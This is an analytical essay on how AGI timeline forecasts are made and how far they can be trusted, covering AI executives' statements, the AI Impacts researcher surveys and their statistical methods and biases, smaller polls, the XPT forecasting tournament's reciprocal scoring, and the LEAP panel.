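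In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He called on the industry to slow down. Someone who privately thought AGI was decades away would have little reason to ask for this, unless the warning was advertising. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers did take the essay as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

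The proposal would hurt Anthropic less than it might seem. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage, and Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Anthropic did commit on its own to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and according to Amodei, that work had begun by November. Giving outsiders this access would be risky for a company whose internal results were much less impressive than its chief executive claimed.

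In the same month as the essay, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, even though its engineers were shipping eight times as much code. The two statements are compatible, because progress could be 50% faster or the speed-up could be too recent to count as sustained, and Amodei was describing the whole industry. Still, most readers would take "drastically faster" to mean more than Anthropic had measured at its own company. Publishing the result did not help Anthropic promote its technology, which counts in favour of the company's candour.

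Anthropic told prospective investors in its S-1 filing that it did not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. This is weak evidence of private doubt, because lawyers write such filings to protect the company. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

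The business plan in Anthropic's S-1 is more informative. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it can't. The S-1's claims on this point are as bold as Amodei's. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing, so when it addresses investors, the company seems to adjust its tone on risk more than its view of progress.

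Leaders' commercial interests evidently leave room for real disagreement. Hassabis gives even odds by the end of the decade, while Amodei has named 2026 or 2027, although they face different pressures because Hassabis's lab belongs to Google and doesn't have to raise its own capital. Yann LeCun is a clearer example. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told AFP that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI, even though Meta was investing heavily in them. But agreement among the founders of AGI companies wouldn't prove much, because they were all selected in the same way.

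**Private and public statements.** In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing development but worried that competitors would not coordinate (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*). After Amodei's essay appeared the next day, Altman said publicly that he agreed, and that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). His private and public positions matched. By contrast, Zuckerberg's admission to Meta staff that agents were developing more slowly than expected suggests that he was less optimistic in private than in public. But chief executives know that remarks to thousands of employees tend to leak, so neither meeting was truly private.

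Days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic researchers warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned over the danger. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested, so he gave up money by resigning.

That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as promotion, but it is weaker evidence that the warning is right, because employees choose AI labs for much the same reasons that founders start them. Departures also give a skewed picture of opinion inside a company, because researchers who resign in alarm make the news, while those who leave because progress looks disappointing probably change jobs without publicity.

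### How much to discount

The strongest reasons to discount executives' forecasts apply even if the executives are sincere. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to become AI executives, they raise money from investors who want to hear about rapid progress, and their short-term predictions have usually been too early. Their main advantage is access to unreleased models, which helps them predict only the next few months. For a date ten years away, there is little reason to prefer an executive's forecast to that of any other well-informed person, and the selection bias is a reason to trust it less.

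The best reason to listen to executives is that those who predicted dates too early were still right about the direction of progress, often when outsiders were not. 80,000 Hours counts them among the most accurate about recent progress and says no group has a better view of the next systems. If AI begins to speed up its own development, they will probably know first. 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will be slower than the leaders expect, but perhaps by only a few years. In March 2025, Amodei gave a 70–80% chance of extremely capable AI by early 2029. A three-year delay would still put that date at early 2032.

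## How does a survey of AI researchers produce a date?

Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of the problems with executives' forecasts. AI Impacts promises its respondents anonymity, so a bold date doesn't help their reputation, and they all answer from a written definition. But the survey team calculates the headline date, such as 2042, from hundreds or thousands of replies, so it is not any particular researcher's answer. It depends on how the team words the question and combines the replies.

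Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey of this kind in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. According to Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the largest group of respondents, 72 of the 170, came from a conference on AGI and were probably inclined toward early dates. AI Impacts has asked a much larger group nearly the same questions since 2016.

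### The questions

Some researchers answer a question about every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and others answer one about every occupation (full automation of labour, or FAOL). In both questions, the standard is that "unaided machines" can do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the wording from the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

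Under both definitions, respondents must also ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted as a juror, and "think feasibility, not adoption". In 2023 the team analysed 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

Each question also comes in two forms, assigned at random. Half the researchers see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each. The other half see three periods and estimate the chance of arrival within each. For FAOL the periods are 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last period is 40 years, because an earlier round used 40 by mistake and the team kept it for consistency.

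### Fitting a curve to three answers

Three answers give probabilities for only three dates. In 2023, the median answers to the first form of the HLMI question were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Someone who gave those answers would not have directly stated the chance of HLMI within 30 years.

Grace and colleagues fill the blanks with a gamma distribution, a standard curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs toward 100%. Two numbers control its shape and its scale. For each respondent, a computer looks for the pair of numbers that makes this sum as small as possible:

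Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

Here tᵢ is the number of years in answer i, pᵢ is the corresponding probability, and F(tᵢ) is the fitted curve's probability at tᵢ. For someone who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, a gamma curve comes close to all three points and puts the chance within 30 years at just under 70%.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that at least 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This error adds little to the sum of squares because the two figures are only ten percentage points apart, yet the fitted odds are 777 times the respondent's.

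Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

Gamma curves also cannot represent an answer of "never", because they all eventually approach 100%. The team replaced "never" with the latest year that any other respondent gave in 2022, and with 100 million years in 2023.

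### Averaging the curves

Next, the team averages the respondents' curves by taking their mean probability for each year. The median date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

That can be very different from the date given by the researcher in the middle. Suppose Chloe, David and Elif answer the HLMI question, and their fitted curves give these chances of arrival:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2055 | By 2065 |
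|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| David | 10% | 25% | 50% | 60% | 68% |
| Elif | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Average | 15% | 25% | 39% | 46% | 50% |

Chloe reaches 50% in 2035, David in 2045 and Elif, let's say, in 2150. The middle date is 2045. The average of their probabilities doesn't reach 50% until 2065, because Elif gives HLMI almost no chance by then and the other two have to average 74%. In 2030, by contrast, Chloe's higher probability pulls the average above David's figure.

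Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data. Averaging gave higher probabilities than taking the middle respondent in the early years, and lower ones in the late years. The two methods happened to give very similar dates near the 50% point. He chose the middle respondent for his own version, but rated his confidence that this was an improvement as "very low".

Averaging the dates themselves would not give a useful forecast. In 2023, the mean answer among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Three answers of "never", each counted as 100 million years, would be enough to produce that mean.

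Averaging probabilities avoids the problem, but it makes little distinction between a sceptic and an extreme sceptic. As Adamczewski points out, forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, while forecasts of 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%, even though the lower forecast is ten times smaller. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. But this fails when anyone's probability is 0% or 100%, and many of the fitted curves are practically at one or the other for nearly every year.

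### Four rounds of dates

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the latest round. The dates below for that round come from Portfolio.hu's reporting.

| Round | HLMI median | FAOL median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

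Some sources, including Portfolio.hu, give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round, which is the figure AI Impacts first published. Small changes to the code and better data cleaning moved it to 2060, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the later journal article. The FAOL figure for 2016 also varies slightly. The original report on that round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put FAOL 122 years away, which would be 2138.

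### Why do occupations take so much longer than tasks?

In every round of the survey, researchers have forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) at least half a century later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job too. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, or very soon after it.

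Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio.hu the team behind the latest round says the same. If the two definitions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording alone changed the answers. But the two sets of questions differ in more than their definitions.

One difference is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Researchers who worry about wars or other catastrophes would therefore give later dates for FAOL. This could explain the gap at the median, but only if they worry a great deal. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original calculation for 2023, the HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110, the year the FAOL curve reaches 50%. (The published FAOL date is 2116.) If respondents saw a 37.5% chance of a disruption that ended progress for good,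 they would give FAOL only 62.5% of the probability they gave HLMI, which would lower 80% to 50%.

The early years don't fit this explanation. With the same 37.5% chance of disruption, the FAOL curve should reach 20% in about 2037, but it doesn't until 2051.

The questions that come before FAOL may matter more. Respondents first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they name an occupation they think will be among the last to go and estimate a date for it. This makes them think about the hardest case just before they estimate FAOL, which can't arrive until the last occupation is automatable. Respondents asked about HLMI get no such prompt, and may picture a typical task instead of the most difficult one. This seems the most plausible of the explanations, and AI Impacts could test it by giving some respondents the FAOL question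 without the earlier ones.

The preprint adds two possibilities that came up when the team tested its questions on researchers. Some people may assume that occupations include physical work, which is hard for robots, but that tasks do not. Others may date FAOL to when employers adopt the machines, despite being instructed not to.

The occupations that respondents named as among the last to be automated are evidence against the idea that the physical side of jobs is what delays FAOL. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. If physical work were the main obstacle, we would expect more respondents to name plumbers and electricians. However, the respondents do computer and mathematical work themselves and may overestimate how hard it is to automate.

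The team also estimated a date in a third way, by asking researchers how far their own area had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it and projecting the rest at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI in 2023 and far below the 93 years for FAOL. This doesn't settle which question is better, because the projection covers single areas of AI, while HLMI and FAOL both depend on the slowest area.

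### Naming a year or naming a chance

The form of the question also affects the date, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, the combined answers of researchers asked to name a year for each probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away. The combined answers of those asked to name a probability for each period put it 34 years away. Asking for years also produced earlier dates in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts, so the team weights them equally, and the published date falls between the two.

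Adamczewski's tables of raw answers show how large the differences are before any fitting or averaging. These are the median answers from 2023:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within the longest period offered | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |

The survey randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of the HLMI question. People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI typically said 20, while people asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years typically said only 30%.

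The effect also appears for near, concrete events such as the automation of retail sales work. The typical respondent asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2043. Among respondents asked for years, about 85% put the 50% date earlier than 2043.

One possible reason is that the periods themselves act as a hint. A researcher who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may take this as the natural timescale for the question and reserve some probability for the later periods. The survey wasn't designed to test this.

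### A range instead of a date

Adamczewski thinks it is a mistake to summarize the survey with only the year in which the chance reaches 50%, because a single year doesn't show how uncertain the typical researcher is or how much researchers disagree. He recommends giving at least the years by which the chance reaches 20% and 80%, and the spread of opinion if there is room.

| 2023 round | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
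|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

In his shortest summary, he gives 2048 to 2103 as the most likely period for full automation to become possible. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving it less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter giving it more than 60%.

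The original graphs make the disagreement among researchers easy to miss. Their narrow band around the average curve shows how precisely the survey estimated the average. The band gets thinner as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much. The researchers may also underestimate the disagreement themselves. In the 2023 survey, only 10% of the 671 researchers asked said their view on the timing of HLMI differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's.

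To get a single range, Adamczewski makes a more debatable choice. He treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. His practical reason is that if a survey offers two dates, people will repeat the one they prefer. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 results, seven gave at least one of the two dates. All seven reported HLMI, and only one also mentioned FAOL.

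However, it is hard to say what event the pooled median of 2073 refers to. It is 26 years later than the HLMI date in Adamczewski's table and 37 years earlier than the FAOL date. He replies that Grace and colleagues already pool the two forms of each question, although these also give very different answers. But both forms plainly ask about the same event, and nobody has established whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event.

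Pooling also hides a split within the FAOL answers. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents puts the chance near zero and another puts it near 100%, so a figure in the middle describes few of them. A range is clearly better than a median, but a separate range for each question seems better still.

### Can the trend be right if the level is wrong?

A change of wording can move the survey's date by half a century, so the survey gives little help to someone choosing between planning for 2042 and planning for 2098. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, and her colleagues write that such large effects suggest that even the combined answers to any one question are not an accurate guide. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

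The change from one round to the next could still be informative, as long as the error in the forecasts stays the same. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical so that rounds can be compared, including both definitions and both forms.

The error has shrunk in years, with the gap between HLMI and FAOL falling from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in the latest round, but it has been much steadier as a proportion. The wait for FAOL was 3.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2022 (142 years against 38), 3.9 times as long in 2023 and 4.1 times as long in December 2024. The wording seems to multiply the wait by about four, regardless of its length.

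Answers to the two questions have therefore shifted by fairly similar amounts. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for HLMI fell by 37% and the wait for FAOL by 35%. Over the next fourteen months they fell by 25% and 20%. Results from the two forms of the HLMI question also suggest that the shift is real, because even the form that produces later dates gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022.

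From 2016 to 2022, however, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 more specific tasks with those from the 2016 round, and researchers in the later rounds expected 15 of the tasks to take longer than researchers in 2016 had. The trend toward earlier dates is consistent only from 2022 onward, so it is based on three rounds and the two changes between them.

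It is also a trend in opinion. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the survey can't show whether researchers overreacted to it or had been too slow to notice what was coming. There is some reason to suspect they had been too slow, because people who make full use of what they know should be as likely to move their dates later as earlier, and the HLMI date has moved earlier every time. Two big moves in the same direction could easily be chance. But if researchers have been updating too slowly, the same people would probably give AI Impacts a date earlier than 2042 today.

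## Whom do the surveys miss, and how fast do their answers age?

AI Impacts' 2042 date comes from answers that researchers gave in December 2024. The survey team had emailed 19,874 addresses of people who published in 2023 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. Portfolio.hu reports that 2,052 people responded, or about 10%. After removing those it had invited by mistake, the team analysed answers from 1,580 respondents.

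The date could therefore be off for reasons unrelated to the wording of the questions. Some of the people who know most about advanced AI were not invited, nine in ten of those invited did not respond, and the results came out 21 months later.

### Authors are not the same as experts

A survey's sampling frame is the list from which it draws invitations. Using a list of published authors prevents the survey team from picking people for their opinions. But the list may include a doctoral student whose only publication is a conference paper on medical imaging. It also leaves out engineers who train large models but never publish, and most chip designers and economists.

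In the 2023 round, respondents had typically worked in their area of AI for five years, and only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues describe them as experts in AI research rather than forecasting.

The choice of academic venue seems to matter little. The 2022 round covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 round added the other four. In 2023, respondents from the original two venues and those from the new ones differed by about three months on the date for HLMI, and by about six years on the much later date for full automation of labour. This comparison doesn't cover people who publish at none of the six.

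Many of those people work at frontier companies, which build the most capable models. These companies have been publishing less at the six venues, so the AI Impacts team thinks its sample probably contains too few of their researchers. The team could still invite someone who published in 2023 and joined a frontier company in 2024, but not someone who had done only confidential work since 2021.

Their absence probably makes the survey's dates later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier labs. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how large the difference is across the field, and doubting explosive growth is not quite the same as expecting HLMI to arrive late. Sarma and colleagues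 also warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, which would make the dates earlier.

Even a large correction for underrepresented frontier researchers might not change a survey's overall result much. Suppose they make up 2% of respondents but should make up 10%, and 60% of them expect HLMI by 2035, compared with 30% of everyone else. Correcting their weight would raise the overall share from about 31% to 33%. A reader who thinks these researchers know more than other respondents would want to see their answers separately.

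### The people who did not respond

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected in a comment that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

The survey's response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in the latest round. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys which suggests that about 10% is normal when a team contacts more than 20,000 people. It also notes that a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. But a survey with a normal response rate can still have a badly biased sample.

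In 2023 the team tried to attract respondents regardless of their opinions. In a pilot, it offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey typically took 16 minutes, and the invitation described its topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished, so few people can have quit partway through because the questions annoyed them.

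The team then looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The $50 payment may explain part of this, since it means more to a student than to a senior engineer.

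Of these differences, only the one for Asia is clearly linked to timelines. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of those whose region the team knew, and correcting for their lower response rate would raise that to about 46%. That increase would make the average forecast less than a year earlier. Citation counts and years in the field had no significant effect on the dates, although each comparison covered only a little over 200 people.

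These checks can detect bias linked to job, gender, region or seniority, but not bias linked to opinion. If one professor answers because she expects HLMI soon, and another of the same age at the same university deletes the email because he thinks the subject is silly, public records may not show any difference between them. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might decline because of their views, though she doubts the figure is that high.

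Her best evidence on opinion is about risk. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as the whole group. The same comparison for HLMI dates would be useful.

### How far could the answer move?

Suppose 30% of respondents expect HLMI by 2035, meaning that they give it at least a 50% chance by then. (This figure is only for illustration.) The share among all the researchers invited is

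P = r × s + (1 − r) × n

where r is the response rate, s is the share among respondents and n is the share among non-respondents. With a response rate of 10%, P = 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × n. If none of the non-respondents expect HLMI by 2035, P is 3%. If all of them do, it is 93%.

In a more realistic case than either extreme, researchers who expected HLMI by 2035 would have been 60% as likely to respond as everyone else, which is roughly the largest gap the team found between groups in 2023. If 417 of every 1,000 invited researchers expected HLMI by 2035, responses from them and from the other 583 would arrive in the ratio 250 to 583, because 0.6 × 417 is about 250. The survey would then show 30%, as it did, even though the true share was 42%. If the bias were equally large in the other direction, the true share would be about 20%.

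| Assumption | Share of all invited researchers expecting HLMI by 2035 |
|---|---|
| No non-respondent expects it | 3% |
| Those who expect it respond more readily (others are 60% as likely) | 20% |
| Opinion has no effect on who responds | 30% |
| Those who expect it respond less readily (60% as likely as others) | 42% |
| Every non-respondent expects it | 93% |

If all 1,580 people had answered this question, the usual margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. That margin accounts for chance differences in who is sampled and assumes that people's opinions don't affect whether they respond. A moderate bias of the kind in the table is about five times as large, and inviting more people would not reduce it.

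A higher response rate helps little unless it is very high. At the 2023 round's response rate of 15%, the extremes would be about 5% and 90%.

### Old answers reported as new

Grace and colleagues collected the survey answers in October 2023 and posted a preprint on 5 January 2024. The journal version came out in October 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* then presented the survey as released "this month", without mentioning that the answers were two years old.

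By then, AI Impacts had held newer answers for about ten months. On 31 October 2025 Grace wrote that the results of the 2024 round were "coming soon", and they appeared in September 2026. So readers in late 2025 were learning that researchers expected HLMI by 2047, when the forecast in the team's unpublished data was 2042.

| Survey | Answers given | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 round (preprint) | October 2023 | January 2024 | Under 3 months |
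| AI Impacts, 2023 round (journal) | October 2023 | October 2025 | 24 months |
| AI Impacts, latest round | December 2024 | September 2026 | 21 months |

AI improved considerably during these delays. In July 2024, after the 2023 answers came in, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Leading models also overtook PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

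METR's three-hour result for Mythos and the jump in AI-written code at Anthropic both came after December 2024, so respondents to the latest survey round could at most have guessed they were coming.

Delay counts as a bias because it probably pushes the dates in one direction. The HLMI date moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two rounds. At that rate, the same researchers would have said about 2034 in October 2026. But a single change is weak evidence of a trend, and the date moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022, so anything from 2034 to 2042 seems plausible.

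As a survey ages, its forecasts for the earliest years become the most misleading. In October 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, about four years away. Someone who took that figure as current in October 2025 would have thought researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI within the next two years.

### Faster surveys, weaker samples

Cybernews polled 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026 and published the results later that month. The researchers had recent events in mind, including OpenAI's release of Astra and the warnings from Anthropic staff. Playtech reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together, these groups make up about two-thirds of the respondents.

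The sample is much weaker than AI Impacts'. Researchers qualified if they had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints, which is a lower bar than a paper at a top venue. Press reports on the poll don't give the number of people Cybernews invited, so we can't calculate a response rate from them. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 22.3% would be about plus or minus eight percentage points.

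Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Twenty-three people (22.3%) said that AGI exists, but only 20 (19.4%) said that current methods are enough to reach it, so at least three said that AGI exists without agreeing that current methods suffice. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll, suggests that respondents disagree about what AGI means. The sample is too small and the definition too loose for the poll to establish that a fifth of AI researchers think AGI has arrived.

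The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, drew on another group. Its president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and the panel also surveyed 475 people, according to The Decoder. Most respondents thought that scaling up today's approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Barfield contrasted this finding with the early dates that company leaders were giving.

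Researchers can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon. In the Cybernews poll, 54 of the 103 researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 68 said that it already exists or will within five years. At least 19 people must have said both. Some of the AAAI respondents may likewise have expected a breakthrough soon, so their survey doesn't show when they thought AGI would arrive.

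### What a better survey would do

A better survey would invite frontier-company staff as well as published authors, perhaps using the contributor names that some companies print in their technical reports. It would publish separate results for frontier companies, the rest of industry and academia. Some employers might forbid their staff to take part, but the survey team could then at least report how many people it failed to reach.

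To reduce non-response, the team could take a small random sample and try much harder to get answers. Suppose it invited 500 researchers, paid them more, telephoned those who ignored the emails and got answers from 400. If 30% of the 400 expected HLMI by 2035, the share among all 500 would be between 24% and 44%, whatever the other 100 believed. The margin of error would grow to between four and five percentage points, but that increase is small compared with the narrowing of the range from 3–93%. If the team couldn't reach an 80% response rate, it could ask everyone who declined only when they expect HLMI, and compare their dates with those of the respondents.

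Surveys could publish their headline dates in a preprint within weeks, labelled with the month people answered, while the full paper goes through review. AI Impacts released a preprint of its 2023 survey in under three months. A monthly panel such as LEAP is faster, and because it surveys the same people repeatedly, a change in its forecasts is less likely to come from a change in who answered.

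## What happens when experts and superforecasters answer the same questions?

People who know a lot about AI may still be poor at predicting it. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. In the 2022 project, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. In the second project, LEAP, superforecasters surveyed in spring 2026 expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did.

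### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some accounts swap the two numbers. Many of the experts specialised in nuclear war or pandemics rather than AI, because the tournament was mainly about catastrophes. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

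One question asked when a single AI system would pass four tests. It had to get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the results:

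| Group | People answering | Median date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

These dates are now of historical interest. Forecasters last updated their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The four tests are also much easier than LEAP's definition of AGI.

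The groups also disagreed on a question more directly about AGI, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050, and the median expert gave it 45.5%.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

Organisers can't wait until 2060 to award prizes, so for its long-range questions the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The organisers recruit people with strong track records, split them into two groups that don't communicate, and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median.

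Ideally, a forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully will do the same, because that is the best way to guess their answer. But forecasters could also match each other without doing any work. Suppose three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers agree. They would win if they all researched the question and said 500 million, but also if they all just said zero. Karger and colleagues argue that this shortcut no longer works if everyone knows that at least one participant will do the research regardless, because the others then have to do it too to match her answer.

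Their mathematical model gives each forecaster a payoff of

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is her forecast, θ is the true answer, f̄ is the average forecast of the others, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. The weights α and π show how much she cares about the truth and about the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say:

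f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of f̄) / (α + π)

In the model, everyone's information is imperfect but unbiased, so a forecaster's best guess about the others' answers is the same as her best guess about the truth, and she reports it honestly.

The prize gives her a reason to misreport her forecast when she thinks the others are wrong. Suppose Farah believes AGI will arrive in 2045 but expects the other group's median to be 2060. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, her best answer is halfway between, around 2052. If the prize matters four times as much to her, it is 2057. If everyone in both groups is in Farah's position, they will all win prizes by reporting dates well after 2045, and the groups will appear to agree on a date that nobody believes.

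Private information causes a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing by using it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find such information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of coming across the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this argument doesn't apply to confidential results at an AI company, and an employee who has seen them would earn more by forecasting as if she hadn't.

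The method did well in a randomised test. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions about matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June, less than four weeks away. One group competed for accuracy prizes, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a prize draw in which accuracy didn't count. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which assessed the whole range of each forecast, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

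This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but weak evidence that it works for forecasts decades ahead. The best way to guess a superforecaster's forecast of next month's oil price is to look up today's price, which is also the best way to forecast the price itself. The superforecasters in the experiment were also competing for accuracy prizes. In a forecast for 2060, neither group gets feedback from actual outcomes, so an error that everyone shares doesn't lower anyone's score.

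### Four months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views on the risk of catastrophe, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments. The experts were more pessimistic about that risk. The two groups' median dates for advanced AI were still 14 years apart at the end of the study.

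Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. If reciprocal scoring had pushed everyone toward a consensus, both should have fallen. The superforecasters may have converged because they were conforming or because they persuaded each other. There were only nine AI experts, so one or two people changing their minds could account for the increase in that group.

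The teams' written summaries help explain why the debate didn't settle much. Those who expected AI early pointed to recent progress and thought that models would keep improving as they got larger. Those who expected it late thought that training data might run out, that the last part of the problem might be the hardest, and that past predictions about AI had a poor record. Some argued that AI systems struggle to generalise, and others answered with Gato, a DeepMind system that could do many different tasks. Each side could accept the other's facts and still disagree about what would happen when companies built much larger models, and only building them could settle that.

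### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its first three monthly surveys:

| Group | People | Where they came from | Pay per survey | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | Lists of leading researchers, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers | $167 | 44 minutes |
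| Superforecasters | 60 | The forecasting company Good Judgment | $83 | 90 minutes |
| Public | 1,400 | Participants in earlier online studies | $8 | 29 minutes |

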